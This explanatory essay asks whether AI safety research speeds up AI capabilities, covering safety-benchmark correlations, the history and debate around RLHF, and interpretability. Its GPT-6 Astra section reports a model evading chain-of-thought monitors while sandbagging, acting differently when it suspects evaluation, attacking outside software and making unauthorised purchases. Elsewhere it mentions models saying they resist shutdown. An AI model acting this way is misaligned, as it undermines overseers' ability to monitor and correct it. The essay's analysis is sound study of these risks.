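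In the UCL survey, 3,718 people had a chance to raise harm from safety research unprompted, in response to an open question. None of the categories the team used to sort the answers covers it, although 5% of respondents complained about hype and 1% feared that AI progress might slow down. But a person could believe that safety research does some harm without considering it the most worrying thing about AI.

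A better survey would name one kind of work, such as RLHF, and ask whether the world would be better or worse today if nobody had done it. It would need to offer "no difference" as a separate answer, to distinguish useless work from harmful work. It would also need to ask whether respondents want AI to arrive sooner, because that affects whether they count speeding it up as harm.

Even then, AI researchers would be experts on only part of the question. They are well placed to judge whether a safety method makes a model more capable. But most of them know no more than other well-informed people about whether a company would have released the model anyway, or whether a rival would soon have found the same method, because those questions depend on business decisions and competition.

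## Measuring whether safety benchmarks track general capability

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way to test whether a safety method also makes models more capable. In 2024, Hendrycks and a larger team applied the same idea to the benchmarks that safety researchers use, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

### The balance test

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a new method improves a safety metric, such as how well a model spots unusual inputs. They also ask researchers to measure its effect on general ability, such as accuracy at labelling photographs or points scored in Atari games. The method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability. A more cautious researcher would also want the effect on capability to be close to zero, because greater capability makes it easier for a model to do harm as well as to avoid it.

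The safety measurement alone can mislead, because models that label photographs more accurately also tend to be better at spotting anomalies. Suppose models with 70% accuracy typically score 80 on an anomaly test, and models with 80% accuracy typically score 90. A new model with 80% accuracy scores 91. That is 11 points higher than the typical score for models with 70% accuracy, but only one of those points is progress in safety beyond what greater accuracy would have brought.

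Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Six of its questions concern capabilities. In shortened form, they are:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How might it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks?
- Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study?
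- Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions?
- Among people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does it improve safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of them?

One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's completed examples concerns adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. This makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures and takes considerably more compute, so the method easily passes the balance test. But the same drawbacks count against it on another question, which is whether a method conflicts with capability or profit. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that most image classifiers in practical use are trained without it. The drawbacks that help a method pass the balance test can therefore also keep companies from adopting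 it.

Another example is a set of text adventure games that Hendrycks and others built to test whether AI agents behave morally. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, they modified a popular software library so that GPT-2, an early language model, generated text faster. This helped capabilities research a little, although the games had nothing to do with capabilities. They left the relevant box unticked because other tools already offered similar speed. This counterfactual argument is sensible, but researchers are likely to accept such arguments too readily about their own work.

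Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that there are already plenty of neglected problems to study, and that the rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway. The second answer also weakens their own case for caution, because if other people will soon make the same advance, a safety researcher who makes it first does little harm.

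### How *Safetywashing* scores a model

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked at benchmarks instead of individual methods. They wanted to know whether a developer could raise a model's safety scores simply by making the model more capable. Their method has four steps:

1. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense.
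2. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models. Otherwise, benchmarks with widely spread scores would have dominated.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's total on this combination is its capability score.
4. They calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. Where necessary they reversed a benchmark's scale, so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

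If z is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and w is the weight of that benchmark, then

Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

With only two benchmarks that tend to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average in mathematics and half a standard deviation above average in medicine would score 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 1.1. In the real data, this score accounted for 71% of the variation between chat models. Scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large model from Mistral, to −7.56 for the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen models.

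The fourth step uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the distances between them. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is +1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table below uses five of the real capability scores and two invented safety tests.

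| Model | Capability score (rank) | Safety test A (rank) | Safety test B (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (1) | 71 (2) | 30 (5) |
| Falcon 180B | 2.59 (2) | 74 (1) | 45 (3) |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (3) | 60 (3) | 41 (4) |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (4) | 52 (4) | 66 (1) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (5) | 40 (5) | 58 (2) |

For test A, only the top two models change places, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. More capable models tend to score as safer on this test. For test B, Σd² = 16 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 36 and ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, so more capable models tend to score as less safe.

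Ren and colleagues report these correlations as percentages and call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average. The 40% threshold is reasonable because, with 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% could easily be due to chance.

### Which safety measures rise with capability

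About half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. The table below gives the main results for chat models.

| As models become more capable | What the benchmark tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score improves | Answering questions on long texts and graduate-level science (used in research on scalable oversight) | 89% and 78% |
| | Recognising what is morally wrong | 82% |
| | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
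| | Producing answers that people prefer | 79% and 62% |
| | Resisting older kinds of attack, such as typos and paraphrases | 46% to 82% |
| Weak relation or none | Avoiding bias (three benchmarks) | −37% to 33% |
| | Knowing how sure to be (root mean square calibration error) | 20% |
| | Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −43% to −28% |
| Safety score gets worse | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
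| | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy, not with the capability score. The correlation in the last row is negative almost by definition, because correct answers about dangerous subjects lower a model's score on that benchmark, and more capable models answer more questions correctly on most subjects.

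The results on ethics are more surprising. More capable models are better at recognising wrongdoing, but they don't behave better in the games and are more inclined to flatter users. A language model's ability to recognise what is right seems to be separate from whether it does it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of newer tests, similarly reports that in several of them, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

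Two measures of the same subject can correlate with general capability in opposite directions. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and unambiguous ones, where the text contains the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlate at −37% with capability, and scores on the unambiguous ones at 77%. BBQ includes the unambiguous questions for comparison, but Google DeepMind listed them among the safety results for its Gemma models.

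Calibration shows why this happens. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts, and lower is better:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

If a model is equally confident about every answer, its Brier score is the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). A model that is right 70% of the time and 70% confident is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that is right 95% of the time but only 85% confident is less well calibrated, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575. Across chat models, the Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Root mean square calibration error, which uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy, has a 20% correlation.

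Ren and colleagues take these results as a warning against deciding by argument which research is about safety. For each disputed area, they collected plausible arguments on both sides. On attacks against models, for example, some people say that a superintelligence would not fall for trivial tricks, and others reply that even intelligent people fall for optical illusions. Neither argument implied the actual result, which was that resistance to old attacks rose with capability while resistance to jailbreaks did not.

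They make three recommendations:

- Anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.
- Researchers should design benchmarks that do not simply rise with capability.
- Developers should not claim that a model is safer unless its safety has improved by more than its capability would explain.

*Safetywashing* argues that rules for using a benchmark, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, are not enough, because researchers may stop following them. Early research on how image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures adjusted for each model's general accuracy, but later work dropped the adjustment. The paper also advises researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, rather than those that larger models will solve anyway. By that standard, models' tendency to flatter users deserves more attention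 than their tendency to repeat common misconceptions.

### What a correlation cannot show

A correlation across models does not show whether a particular paper sped up AI. TruthfulQA has an 81% correlation with capability across models, but a team could train a model to admit when it doesn't know something, and so raise its TruthfulQA score, without making it better at mathematics or more capable in general. Conversely, resistance to jailbreaks is not a by-product of capability, but research on it could still bring forward a release, because a model that resists jailbreaks is easier to sell. Even when a method makes models more capable, its effect on timing depends on how soon somebody else would have found it, which benchmarks do not measure.

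If a safety property improves with capability, this is better evidence that research on it is redundant than that it is harmful, because companies will make their models more capable anyway and the property will improve without help from safety researchers. The property may still matter a great deal in the meantime. A hospital that uses a model today needs it to make fewer false statements now, even if next year's model will make fewer.

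A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that awarded points by tossing a coin would have a correlation of about zero. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compared how 56 benchmarks rank models, suggests that this is a practical concern. Benchmarks for the same capability mostly agreed with one another, but those labelled as tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations with one another that were close to zero or negative. The study does not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. If so, a low correlation with capability on three bias benchmarks reveals little about bias research as a whole.

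The choice of models also matters. Ren and colleagues used openly available models from 2023 and 2024, and eight of the 26 chat models came from the Qwen family, so the sample had fewer than 26 independent cases. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents and shows how misleading a small sample can be. With seven models, two of the benchmarks seemed to conflict (ρ = −0.64), with agents that scored as safer on one tending to score as less safe on the other. With 18 models, the conflict disappeared (ρ = +0.02). The first result was not statistically significant, since a sample of seven needs a correlation of about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level.

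After adjusting for each model's knowledge, Wang and colleagues also found no link between its scores on the three broader safety benchmarks and its success at practical tasks. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that safety work on agents is really capabilities work, though 18 models are too few to rule out a modest link. The *Taxonomy* review describes preliminary evidence for a different worry. In several tests, more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave without any prompting.

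Many newer benchmarks cannot be used for the balance test because they measure only safety. This is true of 24 of the 40 behavioural benchmarks in the review. A researcher who uses one has to check separately whether a method also changes how useful the agent is.

### A current case: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, in September 2026. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the models did office tasks in realistic email, browsing and sales software. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted "misaligned outcomes", such as unauthorised purchases and leaks of private data.

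| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes, model alone | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Misaligned outcomes, with a confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Success at operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Control over its own written reasoning (higher is worse for monitoring) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The confirmation policy is a set of written instructions on when the model must stop and ask for the user's approval. Users get it by default, so the fall from 8.0% to 3.0% with the policy is closer to what they would experience than the fall from 18.8% to 3.4% without it. Adding the policy to Sol cut its rate by 10.8 percentage points, about 70% of the improvement from replacing Sol with Astra without the policy. The policy is a good example of a safety measure that reduces harm without making the model more capable.

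It is less clear whether Astra's greater capability explains all of its improvement. Its computer-use scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post also rose, and it needed about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. The Next Web (2026) lists larger gains on other benchmarks, including a rise from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Some misaligned outcomes may be plain mistakes, such as sending the wrong file to a customer, which a more capable model would make less often.

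Two comparisons suggest that capability is not the whole explanation. On a benchmark of medical work for clinicians, the three versions of GPT-5.6 ranked, from lowest to highest, Luna, Terra and Sol. Their rates of misaligned outcomes without the policy were 19.7%, 13.5% and 18.8%, in that order, so Sol was hardly safer than Luna. The GPT-5.6 models also showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to changes throughout its training, from the choice of data to the grading of the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the best comparison would be a version of Astra trained without those changes, which OpenAI did not publish.

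Astra's behaviour improved, but its reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists both changes among the most important facts about the release. Models like Astra write out a chain of thought before they act, and a second model reads it for signs of bad intentions. Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra can also change how it writes them when told to. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test without being caught, Astra could evade monitors built to detect this.

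Some details are reassuring. Monitors that saw only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI has not found the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning but is fairly sure that the architecture is not responsible. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, questions this and suggests that a new technique called recurrent depth may be the cause.

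The loss of monitorability also weakens some of the evidence for better behaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. But it judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so a model that revealed less there might be flagged less often for the same conduct. The office test is less affected, because an unauthorised purchase is visible whatever the model wrote beforehand.

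Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

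It is therefore hard to calculate a single balance between safety and capability for Astra, because it is more capable than Sol and its measured behaviour is better, but its reasoning is less transparent. Someone who cares mainly about unauthorised purchases would call Astra a clear improvement, while someone who fears that a future model will deliberately deceive its developers might give up some of the better behaviour to keep the reasoning readable.

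OpenAI's decision to release Astra also bears on the argument that safer models reach the public sooner. After describing the loss of monitorability, OpenAI wrote that the results of its alignment tests "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". So progress on alignment helped to justify the release despite the setback in monitorability. Whether this increased the total risk depends on what OpenAI would have done if Astra had behaved no better than Sol. It might have held the model back, or released it with the confirmation policy and more monitoring.

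## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a test case

Critics who say safety research speeds up AI usually point to RLHF. People worried about AI risk developed it, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which set off a boom in AI investment. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, has published a rough estimate of how much RLHF sped up AI, and his critics have disputed the figures in detail.

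### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. This is easy to set up for a video game, where the score can be the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's judgements. Their method has three steps:

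1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and says which is better.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. The system practises, with the reward model's score as its reward.

If clip A has score a and clip B has score b, the reward model predicts that

P(a person prefers A to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

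Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Chess ratings work similarly. In the second step, the network adjusts its scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices.

The reward model saves a lot of human work because it can score every attempt while people judge only a few. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The system could learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, but the researchers found that collecting new comparisons throughout training could prevent this.

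Christiano and colleagues hoped their work would reduce the mismatch between what people want and what a system pursues, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the year before. They also openly gave a possible gain in capabilities as a reason for the work, writing that learning to do tasks that have no clear reward would greatly expand the impact of reinforcement learning.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

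Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he wanted to try the method on language models from the start, but a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, which finished its first version in 2019. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for training language models while others there worked on GPT-2. A later project polished the results until they seemed ready for products. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 to work on theory.

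OpenAI's alignment team then applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the new model's answers, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning.

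The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They judged how well each model did what customers had asked, so their preference does not mean the small model knew as much as the large one. Comparisons between models of the same size show more clearly what the training added.

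| 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT compared with | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained only to imitate good answers | 73% |

InstructGPT also made up information 21% of the time on tasks such as summarising a text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

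OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to a Reuters report quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, analysts at the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January and said no consumer application had ever grown faster.

### Christiano's estimate and his defence

Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including early training of language models, put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He calls both wild guesses.

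He mainly argues that RLHF made little difference to companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious faults. He says RLHF would become more important later, but somebody else would certainly have built it by then. He also dislikes the idea of slowing AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compares to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

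He claims RLHF helped by letting researchers move on to harder problems. Before 2017, most of the researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if somebody did. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between models, use the same basic method. Building RLHF also gave safety researchers practical experience and a system whose failures they could study.

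Christiano doesn't defend every RLHF project. He wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, for example by getting correct answers from a model when people can't easily judge them, or by finding cases where a model has information that it doesn't give its users.

### The critics

The most detailed reply came from a commenter named Oliver, who was surprised that anyone could call RLHF unimportant so soon after the success of ChatGPT. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, he estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He reasoned as follows:

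- Investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion.
- It could vary by about half from year to year, and about half of that variation depended on which products succeeded. That left $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain.
- ChatGPT, as the biggest AI product in years, could plausibly account for 8% to 20% of this.

Another commenter thought the starting figure was much too high, and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but was probably willing to accept it once he saw how broadly Oliver defined investment, because $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total. He and Oliver still disagreed about what the figure meant.

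| | Christiano | Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF | Little, since imitating good dialogues would have done about as well | At least half |
| Whether others would have built RLHF | Certainly, sooner or later | Doubtful on the evidence so far |

Oliver's estimate is higher mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and because ChatGPT might have started a race between Google and Microsoft. On his figures, RLHF's share of the speed-up is at least four to eight weeks. That is a small part of the time most people expect AGI to take, but it is more worrying to someone who agrees with Soares that some alignment research cannot be hurried. Neither side had a tested model for estimating how much sooner AGI would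 arrive for a given amount of investment.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and then declined further involvement, makes a broader criticism. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". His example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that quickly learned racial slurs from its users. He argues that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions. He compares alignment methods to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random. He admires Christiano's essay but thinks Christiano only partly faces up to the consequences of his work.

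Nielsen is "genuinely torn" about whether people should stop doing practical work. Researchers learn fastest from real systems, so avoiding this work could remove the best chance of making AI safe, but doing it could hasten a disaster. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) adds that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give to anyone, so better control of the AI would not remove it. In *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), he compares aligning a model to making matches that cannot start a fire. Societies rely instead on fire codes, safer materials and alarms, and he wants similar protection against the technologies AI may help people discover.

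### Would somebody else soon have built it?

The idea predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues list many earlier studies and write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. They claim credit mainly for making it work on much harder tasks. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) cites three other papers from 2017 and 2018 on learning a reward from people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had also used human feedback as a reward for language tasks, including translation and dialogue.

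It is less clear that anyone else was about to turn the idea into a good chatbot. Oliver pointed out that before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Oliver answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had warned him that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

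Other groups were also working on models that follow instructions. Two projects from 2021, FLAN and T0, trained language models on large collections of existing tasks rewritten as instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the same collections, people much preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models. Still, others were already trying to solve the problem, and after GPT-3 there was plenty of money to be made by solving it, so a delay of a year or two seems more likely than no RLHF at all.

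Such a delay would have had a much smaller effect on the arrival of AGI. Suppose safety researchers brought RLHF forward by 18 months, and AI progressed 2% faster during those months because of it. AGI would then arrive about 11 days sooner, or about 27 days sooner if progress was 5% faster.

Nielsen's later argument also implies that safety researchers were less responsible for the acceleration than his earlier one suggests. In *Which Future?* he calls methods like RLHF "market-supplied safety", and says that Tay's failure helped give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to develop them. If companies had strong commercial reasons, they would probably have found a similar method without help from people worried about extinction. But those people could then claim less credit for making chatbots better behaved. Oliver had noticed a similar tension among researchers who defended RLHF. They had told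 him that it was harmless because others would do it, but also that it might never happen without them. Christiano answered that he had never believed the second claim, and that the benefit was starting on the next problem sooner.

### Did the method or the release cause the boom?

Christiano thinks ChatGPT became famous because it was built for conversation and easy for anyone to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He says people would have found out eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

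Another OpenAI model provides a rough test of whether RLHF alone explains ChatGPT's success. A few days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a model for software developers that it had also trained with RLHF. One commenter on Christiano's essay found the two about equally good, but only ChatGPT caused a sensation. This suggests that RLHF was not enough without a convenient public product, although text-davinci-003 had only a few days to attract attention before ChatGPT came out.

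One test of whether RLHF was necessary is to compare text-davinci-003 with its predecessor, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate the answers that people rated most highly, without a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. Another commenter had found conversations with the older model unimpressive, whereas ChatGPT seemed better within hours of its release. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. InstructGPT provides a cleaner comparison, in which people preferred RLHF to imitation 73% of the time. That is a substantial advantage, so saying that imitation works "nearly as well" seems too generous, at least as a description of what users wanted.

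An average preference may also understate what RLHF was worth to a company. One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent terrible ones, which may matter more when a company decides whether to release a product. Oliver's example was Sydney, the aggressive chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023. He relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. A different commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it kept repeating itself and two models trained without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, did not. Sydney also read web pages that hostile users could write for it. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example is very weak evidence of what RLHF prevents.

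Most likely, OpenAI's decision to offer a free chatbot started the boom, and RLHF made that decision easier. Both could have been necessary. One commenter gave the example of two founders who would never have started their company alone. Each is counterfactually responsible for the whole company, so their contributions add up to 200%. In the same way, blaming OpenAI for the release does not by itself clear the people who made the chatbot presentable.

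Christiano thought the strongest argument that safety researchers had caused harm was that some of them had helped to train language models at all, rather than that they had worked on human feedback.

### Did safety gain anything that lasted?

Some of the improvement was real and immediate. InstructGPT invented fewer facts, and Nielsen agrees that ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are much harder than Tay to make offensive. But he considers these protections unstable, because further training can undo them. *Which Future?* cites a study in which researchers spent only a few hundred dollars making an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

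The benefit to later research is harder to judge, and the strongest evidence against it comes from Christiano himself. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger, so most of the work meant to follow RLHF did not go well on GPT-3. He concedes in the comments that researchers could have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models. That would make the early work less useful, but not harmful.

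RLHF might also make danger harder to see, because it rewards behaviour that looks good to people, including some that isn't good. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model deceiving its judges. He doubts that companies would look for deeper solutions without it, because they would try many other superficial fixes first. He seems right about companies, but his answer doesn't help a government or a customer who sees only the model after RLHF.

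Others feared that RLHF makes models behave more like agents with goals of their own, but two common pieces of evidence for this do not show that RLHF is more dangerous than the alternatives. Anthropic had found that models trained with RLHF were more likely to say that they did not want to be shut down. A commenter who shared some of this concern pointed out that sufficiently large models without RLHF had shown much the same behaviour. People also cited an essay on how training had made a model's answers strangely uniform, but that model was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had not trained with RLHF in the usual sense.

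### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that developers give up to make a system safer. Ouyang and colleagues measured one after RLHF, when their models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and French–English translation. They greatly reduced this decline by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into RLHF, and people liked the model just as much. Customers preferred the safer model, so for them the tax was negative.

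In 2024 some alignment researchers argued that the field should look for more methods with a negative tax. They reasoned that companies will build more powerful AI anyway, so the best safety method is one that even a greedy company has to adopt to stay competitive. RLHF was their main example, though they did not expect it to be enough for much more powerful systems. They also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, most of whom disagreed that research should be avoided if it had "some probability" of advancing capabilities. A critic noted that this statement is so extreme that even very cautious people might reject it.

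One objection is that RLHF combines two kinds of training. Developers reward a model for being helpful and for refusing dangerous requests, and only the first makes it more useful to most customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth 100 to its users before RLHF, 150 if developers train it only to be helpful, and 140 if they also train it to refuse dangerous requests. The safe version then has a tax of −40 compared with the original model but +10 compared with the most useful version, and a reckless company can avoid the +10 by skipping the refusal training.

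A related objection is that even if safety work makes today's AI more useful on average, the easiest way to build an AI that transforms the world may still be an unsafe one. The extra revenue from today's AI could even help a company build that unsafe system. The researchers who proposed looking for negative taxes accepted this distinction. They said they meant only methods in which the safety itself produces the extra capability, so that nobody could keep one without the other. RLHF does not meet that standard, because the same method can reward a model for writing convincing spam.

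### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Companies still use RLHF to train chatbots. Nielsen writes that all the leading laboratories put a lot of effort into alignment, citing RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic has a model judge answers against written principles. Even Grok, Elon Musk's less restrained chatbot, uses RLHF, though with different settings. This fits Critch's argument that companies quickly adopt any safety method that makes a model do what people ask.

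Developers now have simpler ways than RLHF to use people's preferences. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several, including direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model directly from people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. Another method requires only a judgement of whether each answer is good or bad. These alternatives appeared in 2023 and 2024, after RLHF had proved useful, so they do not show what researchers would have invented without it.

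Human feedback is also no longer the only source of reward. Companies use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and programming, where software can often check whether an answer is right. Christiano and his co-authors designed their method for tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a test for it. Acceleration from training on checkable answers should therefore count against RLHF only if OpenAI's earlier experience with human feedback made that training easier to develop.

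## Interpretability and automated alignment research

RLHF changes how a model behaves, so companies could profit from it directly. Interpretability research explains what a model is doing, and adds to capabilities only if somebody uses the explanation to build or train a better model. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do some of the work of safety researchers, depends on capable AI from the start, and a system that can do this work is probably good at other AI research too.

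### From induction heads to new architectures

Critch pointed out that developers work faster when they understand what they are building. A participant in a forum discussion compared interpretability tools to the debuggers used in computer graphics, and thought it absurd that people build complex AI systems without anything similar. Designers can also use an explanation of what a good model does to find what a cheaper one lacks, as they did after the discovery of induction heads.

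An induction head is a part of a language model that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. If an article mentions "Priya Raman" and later "Priya", the induction head finds the earlier "Priya" and makes the model more likely to predict "Raman" next, even if the name never appeared in the training data. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic gave evidence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given.

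Most language models are transformers. They use an operation called attention to compare each word with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes four times as much work. State-space models are cheaper on long texts because they keep a running summary and update it with each new word, but in 2022 they were considerably worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tried to find out why with two artificial tasks, which they chose because Olsson and colleagues had linked such tasks to in-context learning:

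- **Induction head:** a special marker appears in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to give the letter that followed it the first time.
- **Associative recall:** the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer "2".

They tested small models on the two tasks and larger ones on ordinary web text. The table's last column gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

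| | Induction head | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% | 24.0 |
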